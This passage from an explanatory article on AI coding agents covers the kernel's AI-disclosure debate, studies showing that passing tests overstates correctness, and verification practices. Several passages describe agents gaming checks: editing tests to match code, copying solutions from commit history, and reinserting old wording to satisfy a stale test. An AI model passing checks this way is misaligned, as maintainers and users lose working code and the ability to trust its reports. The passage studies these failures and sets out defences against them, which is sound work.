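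Pinchart replied that hiding AI use also has consequences. Kernel development depends on trust, and maintainers who think someone has deceived them will hold that person's patches to a higher standard or reject them outright. Pinchart could not say whether the penalty for hiding AI use was greater than the penalty for disclosing it.

The incentive to disclose AI use probably differs between contributors. Suppose that *d* is the harm to a contributor from slower or harsher review after disclosing, *L* is the harm from lost trust if maintainers come to suspect hidden AI use, and *p* is the chance that they do. A contributor who cares only about getting patches merged will disclose when *p* × *L* is greater than *d*. *L* is large for someone who has sent patches to the same maintainers for ten years, but small for someone sending a single patch, who has almost no trust to lose. This fits Brauner's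 observation that most people outside the core contributors did not bother to disclose.

A project can change all three quantities. Asking about AI use on every submission raises *p*, because a contributor who wants to hide it must then tell a lie that may be discovered, instead of just staying silent. Stating clearly that contributors who deceive will no longer be welcome raises *L*. The simplest step is to lower *d* by promising that nobody will reject a change because it is labelled. The kernel's guidance, as The Next Web summarises it, instead allows maintainers to demand extra testing for a tool-assisted series, give it lower priority, or reject it without detailed review. Maintainers may well need those powers to cope with the number of patches they receive, but the guidance gives contributors a good reason not to disclose AI use.

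Babka wanted to drop the tag and support maintainers in using their own judgement about patches that look like careless LLM output. This does not depend on contributors being honest, but it does depend on maintainers recognising such output, and the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues trained were right only about a third of the time when they flagged a commit. Maintainers can reject a patch for being confusing without deciding who wrote it, but if they reject it for resembling an LLM's work, they will sometimes be unfair to a person who writes long commit messages.

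Thomas Gleixner suggested, half-jokingly, that the kernel adopt a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Arnd Bergmann took the idea seriously, as a way to decide whom to spend time helping. Explaining a mistake to a newcomer is a way of teaching them, and the reviewer's effort may be wasted if the newcomer only pastes the explanation into an agent. But if a "no AI" label gets people patient help from experienced developers, those who used AI will have an incentive to claim it too.

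### Judging the code on its merits

Another objection is that disclosure is irrelevant because code is good or bad regardless of who or what wrote it. Torvalds made a version of this argument on 13 October, after Pinchart opposed Levin's patch. Linux Stans reports that Torvalds sarcastically told Pinchart to give up compilers and write in low-level assembler, and to write commit messages without a text editor. Torvalds expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

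This is a good argument against banning AI, but a weaker one against asking contributors to disclose it. A project can allow every tool and still ask contributors which ones they used, as Torvalds had proposed in November 2025. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), Pinchart argued that the project should formally record its expectations, even if some developers would cheat, and should make clear what was and wasn't acceptable. Torvalds seems to have taken the second part as a call for restrictions, which may explain some of the misunderstanding.

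The comparison with compilers also ignores what reviewers get to see. Developers who use a compiler submit the source code they wrote, and nobody reviews the compiler's output, whereas developers who use an agent submit the agent's output and usually don't share the request they typed. The reviewer therefore can't see how much the contributor understood, which is what Torvalds wants contributors to be able to vouch for. If the contributor adds a sentence disclosing that an agent was used, the reviewer knows to ask about this.

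Reviewers don't have time to examine every change equally closely, which weakens the merit argument. They need some rule of thumb for deciding which changes to examine most closely, and without disclosure they will use the contributor's reputation or the look of the code.

### What a label does to the reviewer's judgement

A label may lead reviewers to read the code more closely, which is what Pinchart and Kroah-Hartman wanted it for. It may also bias them, so that they think less of the code than they would have without the label, even after reading it just as closely. These two effects are easy to confuse. Rejecting a labelled patch unread, as the kernel's guidance permits, is harder to classify. It may be a sensible use of scarce time, but nobody learns anything about the code from it.

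That same month, Torvalds posted a series of ten patches to relieve a bottleneck that occurs when many processors read the same file, according to several reports collected by Slashdot. He said that Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first draft of the documentation. The new code was 23 times faster in a benchmark built to provoke the problem, though Torvalds expected far less from it in real use. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the code affected the recovery of unused memory. Torvalds passed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

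Disclosure did no visible harm here. The reviewers knew about the LLM and still judged the patches on their merits, pointing out specific technical faults. But the patches came from the most powerful person in the project, whose work few reviewers would dismiss unread. A newcomer who disclosed the same thing might be received less well, and some contributors kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

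A team can test how an AI label affects its own reviewers. With their agreement, it could take old changes with known faults, label a random half as AI-written, and have each reviewer assess a mixture. If reviewers find more of the faults in the labelled changes, the label is helping them. If they find faults equally well in both groups but reject more of the labelled changes, they are biased against the label. The comparison only works if the labels are assigned at random, because in ordinary work agent-written changes also tend to differ from other changes in size and difficulty.

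### Other projects' rules

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, requires disclosure but keeps it out of the permanent record. According to LWN's account of its policy, which Pinchart quotes, contributors must disclose that AI tools helped create a contribution but may not list an AI as co-author or add "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailers for one. Reviewers get the information and the history stays free of product names, but the project gives up the searches that Corbet had in mind.

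The ban on trailers is the only half of that policy that is easy to enforce, because a program can search commit messages for the forbidden lines. Contributors will often break the ban by accident because some agents add co-author lines by default, so a project that copies the policy should also commit agent settings that turn those lines off.

The kernel's October decision suggests that contributors tell reviewers about their use of AI, which Kubernetes requires. Neither project requires a trailer. In July, Brauner had proposed dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each part of the kernel set its own in the guides that some of them already publish. The maintainers who want the information would then enforce the rules, but people who work across several areas would have to learn several sets of them.

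Some projects exclude AI-written code. In April 2024 Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, forbade contributions made with AI tools. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began to presume that LLM-generated code was legally tainted and to require written approval from its core developers before anyone committed it. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions over quality, copyright and licensing, but names none and gives no count.

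A ban on AI-written code gives contributors the strongest incentive to hide their use of AI, because an honest contributor loses the whole patch. The project should therefore expect almost no disclosure and shouldn't treat its absence as evidence of compliance. A ban does give maintainers a reason to close a suspect contribution without a long argument, and the project can cite it if someone later asks what it did to keep such code out. It suits a project that would rather lose good contributions than take on the legal risk.

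A project with no disclosure policy will still receive some labelled changes, because some agents add labels by default. Whether a change is labelled then depends mostly on which agent the contributor used and whether they changed its settings, so the labels are a poor basis for calculating the share of AI-written code.

### Which purpose justifies which rule

| What the project wants | Rule that fits | Condition |
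|---|---|---|
| To decide how closely to review a change | Require a sentence or two in the pull-request description or cover letter | Reviewers ask when it is missing, and don't reject a change for its label |
| To find the faults typical of one model | Require a trailer with the model and version in the merged commit | Useful even if many people omit it |
| To respond to a copyright ruling about one model | Require the same trailer, with an explicit "none" on all other changes | Of little use unless nearly everyone complies |
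| To measure how much code AI writes | An anonymous survey of contributors | Ask about particular changes, since "Do you use AI?" counts people |
| To keep AI-written code out | A ban | The project accepts that it will miss some and wrongly suspect others |
| To have someone answer for each change | A sign-off and a duty to understand the code | Needs no disclosure |

An open project that accepts patches from strangers can rarely rely on more than the first row of the table. Strangers have little trust to lose and may never return, so a permanent record based on their statements will have large gaps.

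The library's team is in a much better position to require disclosure. Its developers know one another, use agents that the team configured, and will still be there next month to answer a colleague's questions about a change. Ana Ruiz has nothing to gain by hiding Claude's part in her fix, and she would lose her colleagues' trust if they found out. A required trailer would take almost no effort and would appear on nearly every change that needs one, so the team can have the searchable record that the kernel gave up, as well as the note to the reviewer.

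## What a passing check shows

A label identifies where a change came from, but the first evidence of whether the code works usually comes from the checks. A successful build shows that the code can run, and a clean scan shows that it has none of the faults the scanner looks for. Most evidence about the code's behaviour comes from tests, each of which runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

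### Tests as a sample

The library's first fix passed every test even though it was wrong, because no test covered the reminders. Any project can have such gaps, since a program meets far more situations than anyone can write tests for. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers judge automatic bug fixes. They say that how much a pass shows depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected results are right, and whether the tests ran as intended.

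Teams often measure coverage, the share of lines that their tests run, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. If the library had a test that confirmed only that the nightly email job finished, the test would run the comparison and pass whether the comparison was faulty or correct.

Test runs can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues describe a study that corrected the software that reads test logs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. The correction alone changed the verdict on 79 submitted fixes. In an older experiment on the PHP programming language, the modified PHP program helped determine whether its own tests passed.

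A bug fix needs two kinds of test. A reproduction test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which shows that the fix made the difference. Regression tests pass on both, which shows that the fix didn't change the other behaviour they cover. Someone has to run the reproduction test on the old code and see it fail, because otherwise its pass on the new code isn't evidence that the fix worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to make programs faster, reports that in 17 of 28 merged fixes the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Ordinary tests check a program's output rather than its speed, so the figure is probably higher here than it would be for bug fixes. Those passes were not evidence of a speed-up, and when the researchers measured 30 merged fixes themselves, 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

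### What tests leave out

Researchers can estimate how much wrong behaviour a set of tests misses by writing better tests. They have done this most often for SWE-bench Verified. Each of its tasks pairs a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). An agent writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the fix passes both the reproduction tests and the regression tests.

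In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks, partly by inventing plausible but wrong fixes and adding tests that caught them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing fixes by the 30 best agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

The one-in-five figure is uncertain because the new tests can be wrong too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 60 fixes to Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They concluded that 8 were correct, and that most of these had failed because the new test required a detail, such as the name of a helper function, that the problem report did not specify. They also found 3 faulty fixes among 30 that had passed both sets of tests. An AI model then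 reviewed the 55 fixes they counted as wrong and judged that for 32 of them, the report may not have required what the failing test checked.

A change can also damage code far from the lines it edits, as the library's did. Running all of a project's tests catches some of this damage. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, PatchDiff, of 877 fixes that had passed the tests SWE-bench Verified selects for each task. When the auditors ran every test the developers had written, 68 fixes failed. The auditors also generated new inputs and looked for differences between each fix and the developers' own. They found suspicious differences in 260 fixes, most of which had passed the full set of tests. Of the 77 they inspected by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. More testing would not have settled those 51, because nobody had written down what the program should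 do in those cases.

Readability and fit with the design are harder still to test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. A maintainer can foresee this problem by reading the code.

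Some design requirements can be tested once somebody has thought of them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pydantic, a Python library, that did what its author intended but altered a public format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer noticed and suggested a compatible design. The researchers collected requirements like this from real reviews, built 303 repair tasks around them and wrote separate tests for the repair and the requirement. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those, about a third, broke the reviewer's requirement even though the task had stated it. The share would probably be lower in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks in which a working repair could break the requirement.

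Tests can't show whether anyone wanted the change. If the library had chosen to send the overdue email on the due date, to give borrowers a last chance to avoid a fine, even a flawless fix for the "bug" would have undone that policy. A benchmark can't measure whether an agent knows when to leave code alone if every task in it calls for a change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) explains that SWE-bench Verified uses only merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue.

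### Passing without solving the problem

An agent that runs the tests while it works can pass them without solving the problem. It may write code that handles little beyond the tested cases, or edit a test to match the code. It can do this without intending to deceive, because there are usually many more ways to pass a set of tests than to write a correct program, and an agent that stops at the first pass may stop at a wrong program. Wu and colleagues cite a study of older repair programs, which searched mechanically through possible fixes. In that study, wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. That ratio does not carry over to language models, which search far less blindly.

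The agent often writes the tests as well. Suppose Ana Ruiz's agent had taken "overdue" to include the due date itself. It would have written the comparison that way and added a test that checked for an email on the due date. The test would have passed because it was based on the same misreading as the code. For this reason, Wu and colleagues distinguish tests that influenced the agent's work from tests held back until it had finished. A test the agent has used is still worth keeping because it can catch later breakage, but it is no longer independent evidence about the change.

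Agents sometimes pass a check by copying an existing solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, from its coding index after discovering that some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history. The copied code was correct, but it didn't show whether the models could fix a new bug, which would have no solution in the history.

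### How much a pass is worth: an invented example

The value of a passing check depends on how many bad changes get through the tests and how many there were to begin with.

Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 50 are acceptable, meaning that a careful maintainer with plenty of time would merge them. On average, 95 percent of the acceptable changes pass the tests (47.5), and so do 40 percent of the others (20). A reviewer then receives 67.5 passing changes, of which 70 percent are acceptable. In general:

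```
acceptable share of passing changes = a × g / (a × g + (1 − a) × b)
```

Here *a* is the share of all changes that are acceptable, *g* is the pass rate of acceptable changes and *b* is the pass rate of the rest. The table shows the effect of changing only *b*, first because the agent retries until the checks pass, and then because the team has better tests.

| | Acceptable changes that pass | Other changes that pass | All passing changes | Acceptable share |
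|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, one attempt (*b* = 40%) | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 | 70% |
| Original tests, agent retries (*b* = 80%) | 47.5 | 40 | 87.5 | 54% |
| Better tests (*b* = 10%) | 47.5 | 5 | 52.5 | 90% |

Retrying gives the reviewer 20 more changes to read, all of them bad. It also raises the pass rate from 67.5 to 87.5 percent, so someone who looked only at that rate would think the agent had improved.

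The share of the original changes that are acceptable matters just as much. If only 20 of the 100 changes had been acceptable, the original tests with a single attempt would have passed 19 of them and 32 of the other 80, so only 37 percent of the passing changes would have been acceptable. Even if the tests stay the same, a team can't assume that a pass means the same thing for a different agent, or for large features as for small fixes.

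The retry row is pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that retrying never fixes anything, whereas in practice a failed test can point the agent to a real fault. Wu and colleagues measured the net effect of retrying on 449 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised their fixes using tests they could see, and the researchers checked the fixes against tests they had withheld. Before revision, 229 of Claude's fixes passed the visible tests, and 50 of those (21.8 percent) failed the withheld ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those (25.5 percent) failed the withheld ones. For GPT-4o, the share that failed the withheld tests rose from 33.0 to 35.9 percent.

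These shifts are much smaller than the invented one. Still, after revision each model had 22 more passing fixes, and the number of bad fixes that passed rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. The extra passes were therefore much less reliable than the first ones. Both models are old, and a stronger model may make better use of a failed test.

### How maintainers judged passing changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing whether agent-written code changes pass automated tests with whether maintainers would accept them. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 agent-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents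 ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers worked on GitHub in private copies of their projects and reviewed as they normally would. They knew the changes had passed an automated grader, but not whether a person or an agent had written each one. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection. For its main comparison, METR sent them only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted those that had failed as rejected.

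The changes under review included 47 written by humans, which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, although on average they rated them as about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. Experts often disagree about whether a fix is good enough. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 automatic fixes, and all five agreed on only 62 percent of them. To adjust for the maintainers' 68 percent acceptance rate on human-written changes, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted scores 50 percent.

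The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate after that adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23 percent would have been merged, so the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the changes that passed. In its summary, METR writes that the maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes even after the adjustment.

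The adjusted gap relies on a baseline of only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some changes from their own projects, which would have raised the human baseline and exaggerated the gap. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them may reflect the individual maintainers' standards more than the projects'.

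The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't solve the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** it fixed the problem but damaged something else.
- **Code quality:** it was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors rather than style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional errors in its passing changes. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

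METR also asked whether the gap was growing. Test pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the analysis included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence weak, and five models are too few to support a trend in either direction.

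The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicted the later acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. A reply in the discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the data ended just before a jump in quality that most users had noticed, around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The flat line shows only that a simple model fits a few noisy points well.

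Because of the study's limits, METR claims only that test scores overstated how often the agents wrote mergeable code unaided, not that agents are incapable of writing it. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. An agent could probably fix many of the changes rejected for style after one reviewer comment. The maintainers had no live checks, because the projects' continuous integration would not run on such old versions of the code. No model in the study was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

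### Whether the gap remains

No published study appears to have repeated METR's comparison with models released in 2026, so the current gap is unknown. There is good reason not to assume it is still 24 points. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The Decoder reported that when the March study appeared, its co-author Joel Becker said AI capabilities were doubling every three to six months, so even large shortfalls close fast.

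Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, is the closest thing to a newer measurement. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and the criteria for what they would merge. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. A change earns points for each criterion it meets, weighted by importance, but scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential, so these percentages are not the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

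The scores also depend heavily on how demanding the criteria are. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6 percent on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5 percent on that version to 26.3 percent on the new one. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, designed the new version to be harder. The benchmark shows that the best models of October 2026 still often missed what maintainers wanted on difficult tasks. But Cognition does not report how often the same changes would have passed ordinary tests, so the benchmark can't show whether the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers has narrowed since METR measured it.

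One maintainer's impressions suggest that AI-written fixes have improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80 percent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals. De Icaza found the early AI fixes not worth merging because they treated symptoms, but writes that over the past year they have begun to land "in the right ballpark". This is one person's unblinded recollection of one project, though that person has read the code.

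### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a change that a maintainer would merge. OpenAI looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified and published the results in February 2026. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. In 59.4 percent of these tasks, the tests or the problem description had serious faults.

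The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The problem report never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that called the function something else, or did without it, failed immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent failed because it received a description of only one bug, while the tests covered all three.

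OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so 59.4 percent is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may include more. These faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every task in 2024 to remove faults of this kind.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. In one example from The Decoder, the task description asked for a single space but the hidden test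 expected two.

In some of the broken tasks, the tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. The figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1 percent. A set of tests can be too strict about a function's name and too lax about what it does, so a team can't assume that tests which fail many changes are good at catching bad ones.

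METR found the strictness problem much less often. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. METR's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because METR's sample was small and not random, OpenAI looked for faulty tests among the hardest tasks, and a faulty test doesn't necessarily fail every correct solution. METR also recalculated its results to allow for wrongful rejections, and the gap barely changed.

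Stricter tests can also reject more acceptable changes. The invented example didn't show this, because its better tests still passed 95 percent of the acceptable changes. If they had rejected half of those, 25 acceptable changes and 5 others would have passed. The acceptable share would still be 83 percent, but the team would have lost 25 good changes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with a worse result, in which researchers used automatically generated tests to filter proposed fixes. Fewer than half of the fixes that passed were correct by the benchmark's standard, and the filter rejected four fifths of the correct ones.

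In everyday work, an agent may respond to a wrong test by spoiling a correct change. Suppose the library asks an agent to rewrite its overdue email in a friendlier tone, but an old test still looks for the words "Your loan is overdue". A developer who sees the failure will realise that the test is out of date and correct it. An agent told to get the checks passing might do the same, or it might put the old sentence back into the email. Every check would then pass, but borrowers would still get the wording the library wanted replaced.

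## Gathering evidence before a person looks

A reviewer still has a lot to find out about a change that passes its checks. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only about four in ten of the agents' passing changes. Much of the missing evidence is tedious for a person to collect, but an agent can run an old version, write another test or take screenshots in minutes. The agent that wrote the change can therefore gather most of this evidence before anyone else opens the pull request.

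### Five steps for a bug fix

Each of these steps catches a different kind of false pass, which is a passing check on a change that nobody should accept. The agent writes its fix between steps 2 and 3.

1. Reproduce the fault on the old code. This catches a fix for a problem that the agent misunderstood or that no longer exists. In the iPhone-app workflow that Grebenyuk (2026), in *Bring Receipts*, describes, an agent that can't reproduce the problem stops there.
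2. Add a test that fails without the fix. This catches a test that would have passed anyway. The failure needs the right cause, since a test that misspells a function's name will also fail on the old code. Anthropic, in a course for Claude users, advises developers to confirm the cause and commit the test before they ask for the fix.
3. Run the full suite of tests. This catches damage to other features, provided somebody has written tests for them. The library had none for its reminders.
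4. Attach the output or screenshots. This catches an agent's claim to have run tests that it never ran, and a feature that looks wrong on screen although its tests pass.
5. Have a second agent read the diff in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the first agent's conversation. This catches code and tests that share one misreading of the task.

The agent that reviews a change may be the same model as the one that wrote it, but its session doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the first agent's mistakes. The reviewing agent should get the original complaint along with the diff, because a diff alone can't show that the first agent solved the wrong problem. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that a separate grader raised Claude's success rate by up to 10 percentage points in Anthropic's internal tests, with the largest gains on the hardest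 problems. Those tests involved generating structured files, so the gain for bug fixes may differ.

Grebenyuk has one agent look for bugs in the diff and another check how the change fits the rest of the code, including any callers it could break. The library's first fix needed the second check, because the one-character diff looked correct but the damage was in the reminders. Before Grebenyuk began reviewing fixes ahead of opening pull requests, the project's own AI reviewer flagged 10 of 23. Since then, it has flagged 1 of 11 similar fixes. These numbers are small, and they show only that the early review removes the kinds of problem the later one looks for.

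### Evidence that a reviewer can check

Grebenyuk wants proof that takes about a minute to verify without building the program. For a progress bar that ran the wrong way in right-to-left languages, screenshots from before and after the fix were enough. Ana Ruiz's fix changes the dates of two emails, so a screenshot would show little. Her agent could instead run both versions on the same loan and attach the result:

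```
Loan due 10 March           Old code    New code
Reminder first sent         10 March    10 March
Overdue email first sent    10 March    11 March

New tests: 4 pass on the new code, 2 of them fail on the old code
Existing tests edited: none
Full suite: passed (link to the CI run for this commit)
```

The two new tests that also pass on the old code are regression tests, so they should not count as proof of the fix.

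A link to the CI run is better evidence than any text the agent pastes. An agent can paste the output of an earlier run, or shorten the output and lose a warning. The CI system's log for a particular commit is much less likely to be wrong, and a reviewer can see at once whether the agent has added another commit since.

The comparison becomes more useful with more loans. Osmani recommends differential tests, mainly for large migrations. These tests run the old and new systems on the same inputs and report every difference. The inputs should be random or come from real use, and the team keeps a list of intended differences. If the library had replayed a year of loans through its first fix, the report would have shown every reminder moving by a day, even if nobody had thought to test reminders.

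If a team can put effort into only one type of test, Osmani suggests end-to-end tests, which follow a user's whole path through the running product. For the library, such a test would create a loan, advance the date and check the borrower's inbox. Osmani also recommends property tests, in which the developer states a rule that should always hold and software generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For the library, the rule could be that running the nightly job twice never sends the same email twice.

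Some claims have no test, such as a claim that the existing tests are sufficient. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Matsakis (2026) has the agent write an evidence file for these claims, listing the inputs it relied on and its rationale. CI confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input later changes, the check fails and an agent has to reconsider the claim. CI can't check the rationale, but other agents can reread it later, perhaps with a better model, and find what the original agent overlooked.

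### Protecting the checks

An agent that can edit a test can make it pass without fixing the code. Anthropic's course describes two defences. A hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, can block edits to test files during a fix. Alternatively, the reviewer can reject any fix that changes a test.

Neither suits every change. If the library rewords its overdue email, somebody has to update the test that looks for the old words. For such changes it is better to let the agent propose the edit but show it separately from the rest of the diff, with a reason. Grebenyuk runs a script that raises a change's risk rating whenever the diff touches existing tests or the CI configuration, and the agent can't lower the rating again. On GitHub, a command such as this one could supply the list:

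```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=MDR main... -- tests/ .github/
```

This check lists the test and CI files that the branch has modified, deleted or renamed, but not new ones. Adding a test to an existing file also triggers it, so a person or a second agent still has to look at what changed. The paths should also include any settings file that controls which tests run.

A team can keep some tests where the agent can't read them, such as in a separate repository that only the CI system can open. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, withheld tests caught many bad fixes that had passed the visible ones. Withheld tests lose their value if the agent receives detailed failure messages and unlimited attempts, because it can then work out what they check. They should cover only what the task description states, or they will reject correct work, as the `get_annotation` test did. Property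 tests offer some of the same protection without secrecy, because an agent can't tailor its code to inputs that the test hasn't generated yet.

Unreliable tests make this evidence much less useful. Osmani warns that flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is correct, train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A program adds small faults to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version. If a test fails, it has caught the fault. If every test passes, the fault "survives", and the tests have a gap.

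Ruiz's four tests check each email on the due date and on the day after. The table lists six faults that a mutation tool might introduce into her fix.

| Email | Correct code | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue | `today > due` | `today >= due` | Caught on the due date |
| Overdue | `today > due` | `today < due` | Caught on the day after |
| Overdue | `today > due` | `today != due` | Survives |
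| Reminder | `today == due` | `today >= due` | Caught on the day after |
| Reminder | `today == due` | `today != due` | Caught on both days |
| Reminder | `today == due` | `today <= due` | Survives |

The tests catch four of the six faults, even though they run both lines and so have full coverage. The surviving overdue fault (`!=`) would send borrowers overdue notices while they still had weeks to read the book. The surviving reminder fault (`<=`) would send them a reminder every day of the loan. Both faults survive because no test uses a date before the due date. Adding one such test for each email catches them.

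A planted fault that survives the tests doesn't always reveal a gap in them. If the nightly job discarded loans that were not yet due before it reached these lines, `!=` and `>` would select the same loans, and no test of the job could detect the difference. Somebody has to judge each survivor, and each planted fault requires another run of the tests, so it makes sense to plant faults only in the lines a change touches.

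Mutation testing can't reveal a misreading of the requirements that the code and the tests share. For example, if both assume the wrong day for sending emails, the tests could catch every planted fault and the emails would still go out on the wrong day.

### How reviewer agents work

A reviewer agent is an AI system that reads a proposed change and reports problems. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents then try to verify each reported bug, which removes false alarms. The system ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts an overview on the pull request, with comments on particular lines. According to Wang, the verifying agents on the Claude Code team vote on each finding.

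The stages depend on one another. More searchers find more bugs but also raise more false alarms, so a parallel search without verification would overwhelm the author with comments. A strict verifier, however, will discard some real bugs. The `/code-review` command in Claude Code lets the developer choose the balance. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the command reports only its highest-confidence findings at low effort and adds less certain ones at higher levels.

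Anthropic's multi-agent review took about 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25 per pull request at its launch in March 2026. A team with 100 pull requests a day would have paid $1,500 to $2,500 a day, which is a reason to save the deepest review for changes that need it.

### What reviewer agents catch

Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced the system. Of changes with more than 1,000 lines, 84 percent received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. Of changes under 50 lines, 31 percent did, with an average of 0.5. The system also flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

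These figures count comments, but a comment is useful only if it is correct. Anthropic, which sells the system, says engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026), an independent study of a collection of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects, reports less favourable results. It compares pull requests on which only bots had commented with those on which only people had, leaving out any that a reviewer had formally approved or sent back.

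| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
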